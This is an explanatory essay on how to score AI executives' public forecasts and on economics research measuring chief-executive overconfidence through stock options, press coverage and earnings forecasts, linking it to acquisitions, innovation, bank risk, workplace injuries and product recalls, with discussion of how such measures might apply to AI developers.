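Amodei's prediction about AI-written code shows how hard it can be to score even a dated forecast. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), on 10 March, he said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He didn't say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) and The Information, a technology news outlet, took him to mean all the code produced anywhere. Nobody counts all the code in the world, so that version of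 the forecast is almost impossible to check. A more charitable interpretation is that he meant the code at Anthropic, for which the company does publish figures.

The forecast's six months ended in September 2025. About a month later, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, concluded that the forecast had probably not come true even inside Anthropic. In January 2026 Boris Cherny of Anthropic wrote that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated (Fortune, 2026). The company's own later figures are lower. Claude wrote just over 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its production systems in May 2026, up from single digits in early 2025, according to iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026). Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reports from the company's share prospectus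 that the figure for September 2026 was over 90%. Montoro points out that the prospectus does not define what counts as a contribution. Counting lines could give a quite different percentage from counting finished changes, which may explain Cherny's figure of nearly 100%.

By these figures, the change was as large as Amodei predicted but took 14 to 18 months instead of three to six. Anyone who had expected Claude's share to stay in single digits would have been much further off. His range of three to six months was also too narrow, which could be a sign of overprecision, but he didn't say how confident he was in it.

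In January 2026, Amodei made a similar forecast, that the industry might be six to twelve months from AI handling most or all of software engineering. Both ends of this range are twice as far out as in his earlier forecast, and the range ends in January 2027.

Amodei has also made a forecast that was slightly too cautious. In the March 2025 interview, he said Anthropic might reach AI Safety Level 3 that year. Anthropic's policy then reserved this level for models that could, for instance, let an unskilled person do what normally takes a doctorate in virology. Contrary Research, a site run by an investment firm, records that the Claude 4 models were the first to require that level, in May 2025, so the forecast came true after about ten weeks. However, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, without having established that the model had crossed the threshold.

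Other executives have also made forecasts that proved too cautious or too optimistic. Altman wrote in a March 2021 essay that computer programs would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, and might become companions within ten. People were using chatbots for all three by 2023. Musk told Tesla investors in April 2019 that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year, a forecast that missed by a very wide margin. Musk's and Amodei's most ambitious forecasts are not yet due. In *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*, Pillay quotes Musk as expecting AI smarter than all humans combined around 2029 or 2030.

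| Forecast | Last deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2019: over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | End of 2020 | Tesla began a small service in June 2025 |
| Altman, March 2021: AI reads legal documents and gives medical advice | March 2026 | In common use by 2023 |
| Hassabis, January 2025: Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google, has an AI-designed drug in clinical trials | End of 2025 | No trial began that year |
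| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | At Anthropic, between May and September 2026 |
| Amodei, March 2025: Anthropic may reach Safety Level 3 | End of 2025 | May 2025 |
| Amodei, March 2025: models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields | March 2029 | Not yet due |
| Musk, February 2025: AI smarter than all humans combined | 2030 | Not yet due |

These forecasts are in the table because each names an event and a rough date, and because enough people noticed it at the time to leave a record. A success rate calculated from them would be meaningless, because they are not a random sample. Nobody could draw one, since executives make predictions in interviews, investor meetings and private conversations, and no complete list exists. Journalists repeat the boldest forecasts, and a modest one that comes true attracts little attention. Amodei appears three times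 partly because he made several predictions in one interview.

Deadlines also bias forecast records. A forecast that something will happen by 2030 can be confirmed at any time before then but cannot be proven wrong until 2030, so some of the most overconfident predictions may not have failed yet. Some executives may also overstate their forecasts on purpose, for example to raise money or get a government to act quickly.

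Amodei's forecast about Nobel-level models is unusual because it includes a probability, "maybe 70 or 80 percent". He also said that progress might stop within months and that people might laugh at him for the next ten years. If his probability is taken as 75%, the forecast will have a Brier score of about 0.06 if it comes true and about 0.56 if it doesn't. Neither result would show whether 75% was reasonable, and people may well disagree about whether a model is as intelligent as a Nobel Prize winner.

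Companies sometimes judge whether their own forecasts came true. In early November 2026, Anthropic considered a drastic acceleration of AI progress imminent, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). A week later, the company announced that it had met its own threshold for such an acceleration. Forecasts like this would be a much better test of calibration if an outsider judged them.

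### Forecasts about safety

All of these forecasts concern what AI systems will be able to do or when a product will arrive. Even the one about Safety Level 3 was about how dangerous a model would be, not whether the safeguards would work. On the safeguards, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations only that the company believed it had "a story" for how to deploy such models safely. He also acknowledged the limits of testing, saying that developers don't truly know what a model can do until a million people are using it.

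Forecasts of capability are a poor substitute for forecasts of safety, because errors about the two can have opposite effects. An executive who expects dangerous models too soon has a reason to prepare safeguards early, while one who underestimates the pace of progress may not have them ready in time. A clear record of bold predictions about capability would therefore not show that an executive underrates the danger.

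Executives who give numbers for danger tend to leave out the details needed to score their forecasts. Pillay reports that Musk said in February 2025 that there was a 20% chance of human "annihilation" by AI. Without a date, there is no point at which to score the forecast. Nobody would be left to score it if humanity were annihilated, and survival would be consistent with the 80% chance Musk gave it.

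Executives could make safety forecasts that others can check. For example, an executive could give a 90% chance that no outside tester will get detailed help with a biological weapon from a new model in its first six months, or a 95% chance that the company's misuse filters will cover all traffic for the next year. Anthropic's eleven-month gap in its filters would have counted heavily against the second forecast. Such questions come up often enough to build a record within a few years. Even a good record would be weak evidence about rare catastrophes, but a record could show that an executive was regularly too sure of ordinary safeguards. Developers' formal risk assessments would be a natural place for these probabilities, since they contain far more detail than executives' public remarks.

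### Judging personality from a distance

Some commentators judge the executives' characters instead of their forecasts. IMD, a business school, published *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn't be made by "dark personalities"* (2023) just after OpenAI's board had fired and then reinstated Altman. In it, Michael Watkins, a professor of leadership at the school, questions Altman's fitness to make decisions about AI, largely because a magazine quoted Altman as saying he kept guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks in case of disaster. Watkins also discusses research on chief executives who are overconfident, narcissistic, manipulative or abusive, and suggests a psychological test that would bar such people from decisions about AI.

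This is opinion, and the evidence for it is thin. Watkins did not examine Altman, and the quotation could equally support the opposite conclusion, since a person who stockpiles gas masks does not seem to underrate the chance of disaster. Watkins includes a sample questionnaire on impulse control, empathy and mood, but he calls it "not an actual instrument" and says that trained psychologists carry out the real assessments of people who control weapons of mass destruction. The American Psychiatric Association tells its members not to offer a professional opinion on public figures they haven't examined, which is known as the Goldwater rule. Watkins is not a psychiatrist, so the rule doesn't bind him, but he too is judging a person from selected public remarks. The research he describes found that these traits can help a company as well as harm it.

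Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, fears that some AI leaders are "falling prey to wishful thinking" when they believe they will be able to control superintelligence. That would be overestimation in the strict sense, but the charge depends on Tegmark's view that developers will lose control of such systems by default. If he is wrong about that, the executives may be judging the technology correctly.

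Researchers who infer overconfidence from tweets or stock options also don't assess the executives directly, but they apply the same rule to hundreds of executives and can test whether it predicts what companies do. A measure that works well on average may still be wrong about any one person.

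## Company records of risk-taking

Economists rely on company filings and newspapers to look for overconfidence across hundreds of companies. Their most common measure is how chief executives handle their own stock options.

### Why late exercise suggests overconfidence

An executive stock option is a right to buy a share of the company at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. Most options last ten years, and the executive can use, or "exercise", all of them after about four. If her option lets her buy at $50 and the shares trade at $70, she can buy a share, sell it immediately and keep $20. That is 40% of the fixed price, so the option is called 40% "in the money".

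An outside investor with an option has little reason to exercise it early, because she can wait for a higher price and spread the rest of her money widely. But a chief executive can't sell her options or legally bet against her company to offset the risk, and her job, reputation and much of her wealth depend on the same firm. If she dislikes risk, she should exercise once the price is high enough and invest the money elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, therefore treat very late exercise as a sign that she overestimates her company's prospects.

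Suppose an executive has $4 million in other investments and could make $2 million by exercising her options today. If she waits, the options will be worth either $4.4 million or nothing. With the degree of risk aversion that Malmendier and Tate assume, she should wait only if she puts the chance of success at 72% or more. If the true chance is 50%, waiting means she is much too optimistic. But an executive who was indifferent to risk would wait at any chance above 45%, so she could hold the same options with accurate beliefs.

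### The rules

Researchers use several rules, some based on options and others on share purchases, press coverage or the company's own earnings forecasts.

| Measure | A chief executive counts as overconfident if |
|---|---|
| Longholder | She at least once keeps an option into its final year, although it was at least 40% in the money when that year began |
| Holder 67 | She leaves an option unexercised with five years remaining, although the share price has risen by at least 67% since the grant |
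| Net Buyer | She was a net buyer of company shares in more years than she was a net seller, during her first five years in the data |
| Press | Past articles calling her "confident" or "optimistic" outnumber those calling her cautious or something similar |
| High Forecast | Actual earnings per share fall below the company's forecast, or below the bottom of its forecast range |
| Point Estimate | The company forecasts a single figure for earnings per share instead of a range |

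The 40% and 67% thresholds come from a model of a risk-averse executive with about two-thirds of her wealth in company shares. The exact threshold matters little for Longholder, because half of the options that executives kept into their final year were at least 253% in the money. At that level, an executive with an option to buy at $50 would pay $50 for a share worth more than $176.

The share of executives classified as overconfident varies widely with the rule used. In Malmendier and Tate's data on corporate investment, 13% of chief executives were Longholders, 61% were Net Buyers, and 51% met a stricter version of Holder 67, which required them to exercise options late at least twice. Part of the gap arises because the Holder 67 and Net Buyer percentages exclude executives who never had the chance to qualify.

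All three rules are designed to detect overestimation. Malmendier and Tate point out that overprecision needn't lead executives to exercise options late, because an executive who is too sure of her forecast expects the share price to vary less, which makes an option worth less to her. Ruth, the hypothetical executive who was too certain of her estimate of harm, might exercise all her options on time.

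For the press measure, Malmendier and Tate searched *The Wall Street Journal*, *The New York Times*, *Business Week*, the *Financial Times* and *The Economist*. They compared uses of "confident" and "optimistic" with uses of "reliable", "cautious", "conservative", "practical", "frugal" and "steady", along with statements that the executive was not confident or not optimistic. An executive's tax bill or a board's rules on share sales can't distort press coverage, but hindsight can. About a fifth of the "confident" articles called the executive's confidence high or excessive, and many of those appeared after a big decision had gone wrong. Malmendier and Tate left these articles out and, when testing which executives buy companies, used only coverage from before an executive's first acquisition.

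Counting words is still a crude method. *Business Week* once described the "ambitious plans" of Wayne Huizenga, head of the video-rental chain Blockbuster, to turn it into an entertainment company by buying other businesses. The article counts as evidence of caution because it called his method of buying film studios conservative. Huizenga is nonetheless a Longholder. Across all executives, the correlation between the press measure and Longholder is only 0.1, so the two measures often classify the same person differently.

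The two forecast measures have a simpler logic. An executive who overestimates her company should tend to forecast more profit than it makes, and an overprecise one should see less need to give a range. Only a long run of forecasts that prove too high is evidence of overconfidence, because even an unbiased forecaster who gives a single figure instead of a range will be too high about half the time.

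### Interviews with future chief executives

The option measures would be more convincing if late exercisers also seemed overconfident in person. Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina (2021), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, tested this with records from ghSMART, a consulting firm that assesses candidates for senior jobs. Its interviewers spent four hours with each candidate, asked for examples of their behaviour from childhood onward, and graded them on 30 characteristics. Of more than 2,600 candidates, 67 later ran a listed company, and nine of those were Longholders.

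The Longholders had significantly lower grades on ten characteristics. The interviewers found them less organised, analytical, creative, hard-working, calm under pressure and open to criticism. They also found them slower to act, worse at listening and less likely to keep commitments, with weaker networks. Psychologists have linked several of these traits to overconfidence, especially poor listening and weak analytical skills. However, in an earlier version of the study, Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020) noted that overconfident people in other research are decisive and react little to stress, so the Longholders should have been faster and calmer than their peers.

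Longholders may instead be less able. They scored lower on a combined measure of general talent, and a less able executive might hold her options too long because she can't work out when to exercise them. Kaplan and colleagues tried to separate low ability from overconfidence by looking at investment. Companies run by less talented executives tied their investment more closely to their cash, and so did companies run by Longholders. The link for Longholders remained after the researchers controlled for talent, so low ability probably isn't the whole explanation.

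Nine people are too few for a firm conclusion. The researchers compared 28 of the characteristics, and one or two would probably differ by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The grades also tend to rise and fall together, so ten low grades are much weaker evidence than ten independent findings. Among the 25 executives who met the looser Holder 67 rule, only four characteristics were significantly lower. The interviewers did not grade overconfidence itself.

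Kaplan and colleagues also had earnings forecasts for 28 of the executives. Those with High Forecasts resembled the Longholders in several ways, including lower general talent, but those who gave Point Estimates did not. This fits Moore and Healy's distinction between overestimation and overprecision. It also means we can learn little from studies using Longholder about executives who are too sure of a risk estimate.

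Poor listening is the most worrying trait for an AI developer, because an executive with the final say on a release can overrule her safety staff simply by not listening to them. The trait appeared among both Longholders and Holder 67s, two groups of CEOs classed as overconfident because they kept stock options they could have exercised at a large profit.

### Other reasons to hold an option

Exercising an option usually brings a tax bill, so some executives may wait to delay the tax. That would make the option measures less accurate, but it wouldn't explain why late exercisers also buy more companies. Procrastination wouldn't explain this either, and more than 68% of Longholders made other changes to their holdings in the two years before their options' final year, so most were not ignoring their finances.

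An appetite for risk is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because it could lead executives both to exercise their options late and to make bold decisions. Kaplan and colleagues add that some executives hedge their shares, which would let a cautious person act like someone who enjoys risk. Malmendier and Tate reply that an executive who is merely indifferent to risk should choose good acquisitions, and that investors should welcome those deals. In their data, investors reacted worse to Longholders' deals than to other executives' deals. Longholders were also more inclined to pay in cash than in shares, at least when the market valued their company below its industry average. This fits an overconfident executive's reluctance to sell shares better than it fits a taste for risk.

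Boards may also prevent executives from selling, and some companies require them to hold shares until retirement or beyond. Malmendier and Tate partly address this by comparing successive chief executives of the same company, since companies' boards changed little over time. The amount of stock an executive owns is a less reliable sign of overconfidence than when she exercises her options, because the board decides how much to grant. Humphery-Jenner, Lisic and colleagues (2014), in *Overconfidence and Incentive Compensation*, found that boards gave overconfident executives a larger share of their pay in options and stock. The researchers think boards adapt pay to personality. But part of the link may arise because an executive with more options has more chances to hold one too long and so be classed as overconfident.

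Executives may also wait to exercise their options because they know something good about the company that investors don't. If so, they should profit from waiting. The average executive who held options past the 67% threshold beat the S&P 500 only 46% of the time. Longholders would on average have done slightly better by exercising up to five years earlier and buying the index, though the difference could be due to chance. They took a large extra risk for no extra return, which is hard to explain if they had valuable inside knowledge.

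Malmendier and Tate then separated Longholders who had gained by waiting from those who had lost. Only those who had lost were clearly more likely than other chief executives to make acquisitions, and inside knowledge can't explain their behaviour. But the two groups didn't differ reliably from each other, so some Longholders may still have been well informed.

### Investment and acquisitions

Malmendier and Tate first used these measures to test their prediction that an overconfident executive invests more when her company has more cash. They studied 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. Each extra dollar of cash flow was associated with about 23 cents more investment under a Holder 67 than under another chief executive. The figure was almost the same for executives who had lost money by holding their options. With Longholder, the effect was clear only in the fifth of companies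 that depended most on selling shares to raise money, which is where the theory predicts the largest effect. In those companies, it was about 50 cents for each extra dollar of cash flow. These figures don't prove that overconfident executives invested too much, since the link with cash can also appear when they invest too little.

The evidence on acquisitions is more direct. In a sample of 394 of these companies, Longholders made at least one acquisition in 16% of company-years (108 of 662), compared with 11% (343 of 3,249) for other chief executives, which made their odds 65% higher. Their extra deals were mostly purchases of companies in other industries, where earlier research had found that buyers often lose value. The press measure gave a similar result. Executives whom journalists had described as confident had 1.8 times the odds of making their first acquisition in any given year.

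Investors seem to have thought less of the Longholders' deals. According to *Who makes acquisitions?* (2008), the published version of the study, the buyer's shares fell by an average of 0.90% around the announcement if its chief executive was a Longholder, compared with 0.12% for others. The gap grew after Malmendier and Tate allowed for how the company paid, how much stock the executive owned and the size of the board. They estimate that shareholders of the buying companies lost $4.39 billion around these announcements. Longholders accounted for $2.15 billion of that, although only about one chief executive in nine was a Longholder.

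Malmendier and Tate could tell from share prices, within three days, what investors thought of each deal. Share prices would be a poor guide to the safety of an AI release, because shareholders would bear only part of any harm.

### Innovation

Overconfident executives also appear to be better innovators. In *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation*, Galasso and Simcoe (2010) argue that an executive who pursues a new technology shows her talent if it succeeds but may lose her job if it fails. An overconfident executive underestimates the chance of failure, so she is more willing to try. The effect should be larger in competitive industries, where success is stronger evidence of talent because weaker managers rarely achieve it.

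They tested this on 290 companies with 627 chief executives between 1980 and 1994. They measured innovation by counting patents, with more weight for those that later patents cited often. The arrival of an overconfident chief executive was associated with a 25% to 35% increase in this weighted count. Companies with overconfident chief executives spent about 17% more on research and produced about 28% more weighted patents for each dollar of past research spending. As predicted, the effect was larger in competitive industries. It was also larger when the chief executive was also chairman and president, and so had more freedom to change the company's direction.

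Galasso and Simcoe found no unusual trend in innovation before a new executive arrived, which suggests that boards weren't hiring bold executives because innovation was already increasing. A board could still have chosen someone bold because it was planning a change of direction. Their measure also leaves out many executives who had short tenures or whose companies' share prices rose too little. The missing executives account for 1,418 of the 3,648 company-years, but the main results hold if they are all counted as not overconfident.

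Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh (2010), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, reached similar conclusions for 1993 to 2003, using measures of overconfidence based on stock options and press coverage. Companies with overconfident chief executives spent more on innovation, obtained more patents and citations, and achieved more with a given research budget. Their share returns also varied more. The greater innovation appeared only in innovative industries. Overconfidence was not associated with lower sales, a lower return on assets or a lower market value relative to assets, so the extra innovation doesn't seem to have come with worse results for shareholders.

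Humphery-Jenner and colleagues found that shareholders can lose when boards give overconfident executives weaker incentives. After an accounting change made options look more expensive, companies granted fewer of them, which reduced the value of firms with overconfident chief executives. This seems to conflict with Malmendier and Tate's doubts about share-based pay as a remedy. Both could be right if options encourage a confident executive to work harder on good projects but don't help her recognise bad ones.

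Frontier AI is innovative and competitive, so these studies suggest that confident leaders could speed up progress considerably. Some of that progress might be in safeguards, which also require research. But patent counts don't measure the harm that inventions do to outsiders. Confidence may also help a developer recruit. Kaplan and colleagues cite research in which overconfident chief executives attracted like-minded employees and won greater commitment from suppliers. An AI developer whose staff share its founder's beliefs may work faster, but fewer of them will notice if those beliefs are wrong.

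### Banks before a crisis

Banking is more like AI development than patenting is, in that a risky decision can be profitable for years before the damage appears. A bank that relaxes its lending standards collects interest from the new borrowers at once, but many of them default only when the economy weakens. *CEO Overconfidence and Financial Crisis* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2016) studied American banks from 1994 to 2009 and found that those with overconfident chief executives were more likely to weaken their lending standards and increase their borrowing before a crisis. During a crisis, these banks generally had larger increases in loan defaults and larger falls in profits and share prices, and were more likely to fail or replace their chief executive.

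A study of only the good years could easily have missed the harm from this confidence, just as an AI developer's clean record is weak evidence about rare disasters. Banks, however, have been through many crises, and their risk can be estimated from long records of bad loans.

### Ignoring corrective feedback

Chen, Crossland and Luo (2015), in *Making the Same Mistake All Over Again*, found that companies with overconfident chief executives improved the accuracy of their earnings forecasts less after errors than other companies did, even though a company soon finds out how far off its forecast was and can adjust the next one. An overconfident executive who learns slowly from her mistakes would do more damage than one who learns quickly.

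Boutros and colleagues found much the same in finance chiefs' forecasts of the stock market, where those with the narrowest ranges widened them least after a miss. Part of the difference in earnings forecasts could have another cause. Overconfident executives tend to run companies with more variable returns, and their earnings may be harder to predict, so a fair test has to allow for that variability.

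An executive who resists accepting a published earnings figure will find it even easier to explain away a disputed judgement about AI safety, such as METR's doubt that Anthropic's models were still below the company's research threshold.

### Applying the measures to AI developers

Outsiders can't use the option measures on most private companies. American law requires listed companies to publish their top executives' unexercised options every year, with the price and expiry date of each, but private companies don't have to. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must disclose these details in its prospectus, so Anthropic's 2026 filing is a possible starting point. However, the Longholder rule depends on what executives do over many years, and a single list shows only what they hold on one date. Anthropic started in 2021, so even a ten-year option from that year would not expire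 until 2031.

Holder 67 could be applied sooner, but the result would probably be misleading. Anthropic's value has risen by far more than 67% since its early years. Until a company lists, executives who exercise options receive shares that are hard to sell and may owe tax on them, so nearly everyone with old options would count as overconfident. Malmendier and Tate avoided this problem by including only companies that had appeared at least four times on *Forbes* lists of the largest American firms. That excluded newly listed companies, whose insiders often can't sell their shares for the first few months.

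Founders are also hard to classify because they usually own shares instead of options, and selling shares means giving up votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, which gives him enough reason to keep them whatever he expects their price to do. Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, so nobody could infer his confidence from his holdings at that time. Alphabet is a listed company, but in recent years it has paid its top executives mainly in stock units. These turn into shares automatically, so the executives never have to decide when to exercise.

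Elon Musk comes closest to being a Longholder, though at the car maker Tesla rather than xAI. In August 2021 he still held options to buy about 23 million Tesla shares at $6.24 each, when the shares were trading at around $700 and the options had a year left before they expired. He exercised them that November and December, within their last twelve months but before the calendar year in which they would have expired, so whether he counts as a Longholder depends on how a researcher defines the final year. Musk also had other reasons to wait. He said that he would pay more than $11 billion in tax for 2021, and selling shares to cover such a bill reduced his control of the company. The shares had risen more than a hundredfold, so waiting does not look like a mistake. Musk's confidence in Tesla may also not be a good guide to his judgement of AI safeguards.

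The press measure requires no company data, and journalists write about AI executives constantly. But an article that calls one of them optimistic may mean optimistic about AI in general, which Malmendier and Tate distinguish from overconfidence in one's own ability. Several of these executives also warn of catastrophe and promise cures for diseases in the same interview, so a simple word count could classify them as either confident or cautious. Even with a perfect measure, there are too few frontier developers to separate the effect of five leaders' confidence from the other differences between their companies.

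Earnings forecasts may be the most practical way to assess executive overconfidence at a newly listed developer. If Anthropic publishes quarterly forecasts, outsiders could calculate its record on the High Forecast measure within a few years. Alphabet doesn't forecast its earnings per share, so the same test wouldn't work for Google. Forecasts that were regularly too high would be some evidence that a company's executives overestimate its business.

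## Company records of injuries and recalls

Acquisitions and patents are weak evidence of how safely an executive runs a company. Injuries and product recalls are closer to the harms that AI executives have to judge. Two studies of American companies examined whether overconfident chief executives are linked to injuries or accidents, and they reached opposite conclusions.

### Two opposed studies

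*Does CEO overconfidence affect workplace safety?* (Chen, Ofosu and colleagues, 2023) found higher injury rates at companies whose chief executives were overconfident, as measured by their stock options. The paper attributes this to heavier workloads and a poor safety culture. The link was stronger at companies where headquarters made more of the decisions or staff turnover was higher, and weaker at those with strong unions or effective governance.

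In *Safety First! Overconfident CEOs and Reduced Workplace Accidents*, Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues (2018) found fewer accidents under overconfident chief executives. They argue that an executive who overestimates the return on investment replaces old machinery sooner and spends more on research. New machinery fails less often and usually has better built-in protection, so workers become safer even if safety wasn't the reason for buying it.

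| | Chen and colleagues | Banerjee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Under overconfident chief executives | Higher injury rates | Fewer accidents |
| Source | Records of OSHA, the federal workplace-safety regulator | Accident data released under what they call the "right to knowledge act" |
| Sample | 50,012 yearly records of individual workplaces | 20,705 yearly records of whole companies, 1994 to 2015 |
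| Proposed cause | Heavier workloads, poor safety culture | More spending on equipment and research |
| Weaker link | Strong unions, effective governance | Strong unions, plenty of cash |
| Publication | Peer-reviewed journal | Working paper, last revised in September 2021 |

Banerjee and colleagues compared companies in the same industry and year, and allowed for size, debt, share returns and the chief executive's age, tenure and bonus. They report 2.4% fewer accidents under Holder 67s, but this figure is misleading. Most companies have no accidents in a given year, so the researchers analysed the logarithm of one plus the number of accidents. The average on that scale would fall by 0.024 if about one company in 29 had no accidents instead of one. That would be a 12% drop from the average of 0.29 accidents per company per year. Another of their models, based on the number of accidents itself,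 implies 55% fewer. Both models show fewer accidents under Holder 67s, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Some of their results fit the explanation about equipment. The difference appeared in accident-prone industries such as mining and manufacturing but was close to zero elsewhere. It was clear only at companies with less cash, where a more cautious executive would probably have cut spending. Accidents fell when an overconfident chief executive replaced one who wasn't, although a board that hires someone bold may already have been planning to modernise.

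Other results fit less well with the idea that overconfident executives prevented accidents by spending more on equipment and research. The main estimates already adjust for this spending, so if it were the only reason for the difference in accidents, the difference should have disappeared. Banerjee and colleagues describe further tests in which adjusting for spending shrinks the difference, but their tables don't include the results. Companies that spent more on equipment relative to their sales also had more accidents, which is hardly evidence that spending made them safer, though this may be because companies with a lot of heavy machinery both spend more and have more accidents.

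### The effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after several accounting scandals, and the stock exchanges began requiring most of a company's directors to be independent. Three of the four researchers had previously found that these reforms restrained investment by overconfident executives. If that investment was preventing accidents, the reforms should also have reduced the safety benefit.

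Banerjee and colleagues conclude that they did. In states without strict labour laws, the difference between Holder 67s and other chief executives was about 30% smaller after the reforms than over the whole period, but in accident-prone industries it was only slightly smaller.

This is weak evidence that the reforms were responsible. The researchers looked only at the years after 2002 and had no comparison group of companies unaffected by the reforms. Accidents also fell from an average of about 0.43 per company per year up to 2002 to about 0.21 afterwards. With half as many accidents, the difference between executives would probably have shrunk anyway. The researchers add that the change was concentrated in companies that had not already met the new rules. That would be much better evidence, but none of their tables shows it.

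Stricter accountability can also make workplaces safer. Shen, Yerramilli and Zou (2021), in *Executive Fiduciary Duties and Workplace Safety*, studied a 2009 ruling by Delaware's Supreme Court that made executives who don't sit on the board more legally accountable. Injury rates at companies incorporated in Delaware then fell relative to those at similar workplaces of companies incorporated elsewhere. An executive who might be sued personally has a reason to prevent injuries, while a more independent board may mainly question large investments.

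### What could reconcile the two studies

The two studies may have counted different things. Banerjee and colleagues refer to a "right to knowledge act", but no American law has that name. They probably mean the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, which requires companies to report releases of hazardous chemicals. If so, some of their accidents may be leaks in which nobody was hurt. The accidents are certainly much rarer than ordinary injuries. At 3 injuries per 100 workers a year, a company of 10,000 people would have 300, a thousand times the average number of accidents in their study. New equipment could prevent a few serious equipment failures while a faster pace of work causes many more strains and falls.

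Both mechanisms could also affect the same injuries. Suppose an overconfident executive buys new machines that cut the risk of injury by 10%, but also makes people work faster, which raises it by 15%. Injuries would then rise by 3.5%, because 0.90 × 1.15 = 1.035. If the faster pace raised the risk by only 5%, injuries would fall by 5.5%. The average result would therefore depend on which companies are in the sample.

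The difference in years is a less likely explanation, because Banerjee and colleagues still found fewer accidents in accident-prone industries after 2002. The measure of overconfidence probably isn't the reason either, since both studies used stock options and Banerjee and colleagues got the same result with a measure based on press coverage.

In both studies, an overconfident chief executive had less effect on safety where unions were strong. Chen and colleagues found that strong unions reduced the harm, and Banerjee and colleagues found that they removed the benefit. Unions may push every company towards a similar standard of safety and so make the chief executive's personality matter less. In a newer study, described by its researchers in Claims Journal (2026), companies had safer workplaces if their chief executives had lived through disasters early in life. Again, the link was strongest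 where unions were weak and the chief executive was powerful compared with the board. Companies whose chief executives had lived through disasters were more likely to invest in safety programmes and to ease excessive workloads, so a cautious leader may improve both equipment and the pace of work.

Pressure to meet profit targets can increase injuries even when executives are not overconfident. ISHN, an industrial safety trade magazine, reported on a study by Caskey and Ozel of companies that met or narrowly beat earnings expectations. At these companies, injuries were more common where employees produced more, and spending patterns suggested that managers had cut safety costs such as training. But an overconfident executive may create this pressure by forecasting more profit than the company can comfortably make.

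Chen and colleagues' result on worker injuries deserves more weight because they measured injuries directly and their study passed peer review, while Banerjee and colleagues' explanation conflicts with some of their own figures. Neither study can rule out that companies with overconfident chief executives differ in some other way that affects safety.

### The 2026 evidence review

Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The role of leadership and governance in occupational safety and health* (2026) is a review by the research institute RAND Europe, intended to inform a new international safety standard. The reviewers screened 1,061 studies published between 2015 and 2025, included 80, and concluded that overconfident leaders are associated with more injuries.

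The reviewers did not consider Banerjee and colleagues' study because it was a working paper and they accepted only formally published academic work. That rule is reasonable, but it leaves their conclusion about overconfidence almost entirely dependent on Chen and colleagues' study. The other study they cite for it, by Qian and colleagues, is about motivation. Injury rates were about 9% higher at companies whose chief executives focused on growth, while companies whose chief executives focused on avoiding errors had 16% to 18% fewer injuries. These results don't establish an effect of overconfidence, because an executive can pursue growth eagerly and still estimate the risks correctly.

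The reviewers acknowledge that most of the research shows only correlations. They graded the studies by design but did not fully assess their quality. They placed Chen and colleagues' study in the third of six grades, which covers large samples without an experiment. Its 50,012 records come from far fewer chief executives, since one person can run a company with hundreds of workplaces. In a similar study by Haga and colleagues, 31,924 workplace records came from 319 companies.

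Haga and colleagues found more injuries and illnesses at companies run by founders or large owners, and fewer at companies whose chief executives drew their power from their formal position. Lee and colleagues found that founders are more overconfident, which might explain part of this gap, but so might other differences between young and old companies. Chen and colleagues found that overconfidence did more harm when headquarters made the decisions, so whether centralized control helps or harms safety may depend on who holds it. This matters at OpenAI and Anthropic, where co-founders are in charge.

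Executives may also believe their companies are safer than they are. In a survey of 1,059 people in the American utility industry, senior leaders viewed the safety climate more favourably than front-line workers did. The leaders may have been overestimating safety, but the survey did not establish which group was right. Workers may know more about daily shortcuts, and executives more about new investments. An AI developer could ask its executives and safety staff separately how well a safeguard works, then test the safeguard to see which group is right.

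Fruhen and Flin interviewed 27 senior managers in the energy sector about "chronic unease", a lasting worry that something may be wrong, which is the opposite of overconfidence. Managers with this attitude described questioning assumptions and looking for more information, which Goel and Thakor's model predicts that overconfident executives will neglect. The managers mentioned 188 consequences of unease, of which 120 were positive and 65 were negative. This evidence is suggestive at best, because most of the managers worked for one company and were describing their own experience.

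Only one of the 80 studies was a randomised trial, which tested leadership training for owners and senior managers of small businesses. It improved the companies' written safety policies, but a year later employees noticed no improvement in their leaders' commitment to safety or in the safety climate. The researchers thought a year might have been too short. Policies may also be easier to change than behaviour, which would be a reason not to judge an AI developer only by its published safety framework.

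### Option pay and product recalls

A product recall resembles a harmful AI release more closely than a workplace injury does, because the people at risk are customers. RAND Europe's review excluded harm to customers. *Throwing caution to the wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) studied recalls at companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but it tested the effect of pay rather than overconfidence.

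Gilroy (2015), writing for the University of Notre Dame, describes a study of 386 chief executives between 2004 and 2011. The researchers calculated the share of each executive's pay that came from stock options over two years, then looked for recalls in the following year. The companies made food, drinks and medical devices, according to the NC State ERM Initiative, and the researchers counted the two more serious of the FDA's three classes of recall. Companies whose chief executives received more of their pay in options were more likely to have a recall and had more recalls.

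A stock option gives an executive a gain if the share price rises but no comparable loss if it falls. Suppose a rushed product launch is equally likely to raise the share price by $10 or lower it by $15. Shareholders lose an average of $2.50 per share. An executive with an option to buy at today's price gains an average of $5 per share, because she can let the option expire if the price falls. She can therefore favour the launch even if she estimates the danger correctly.

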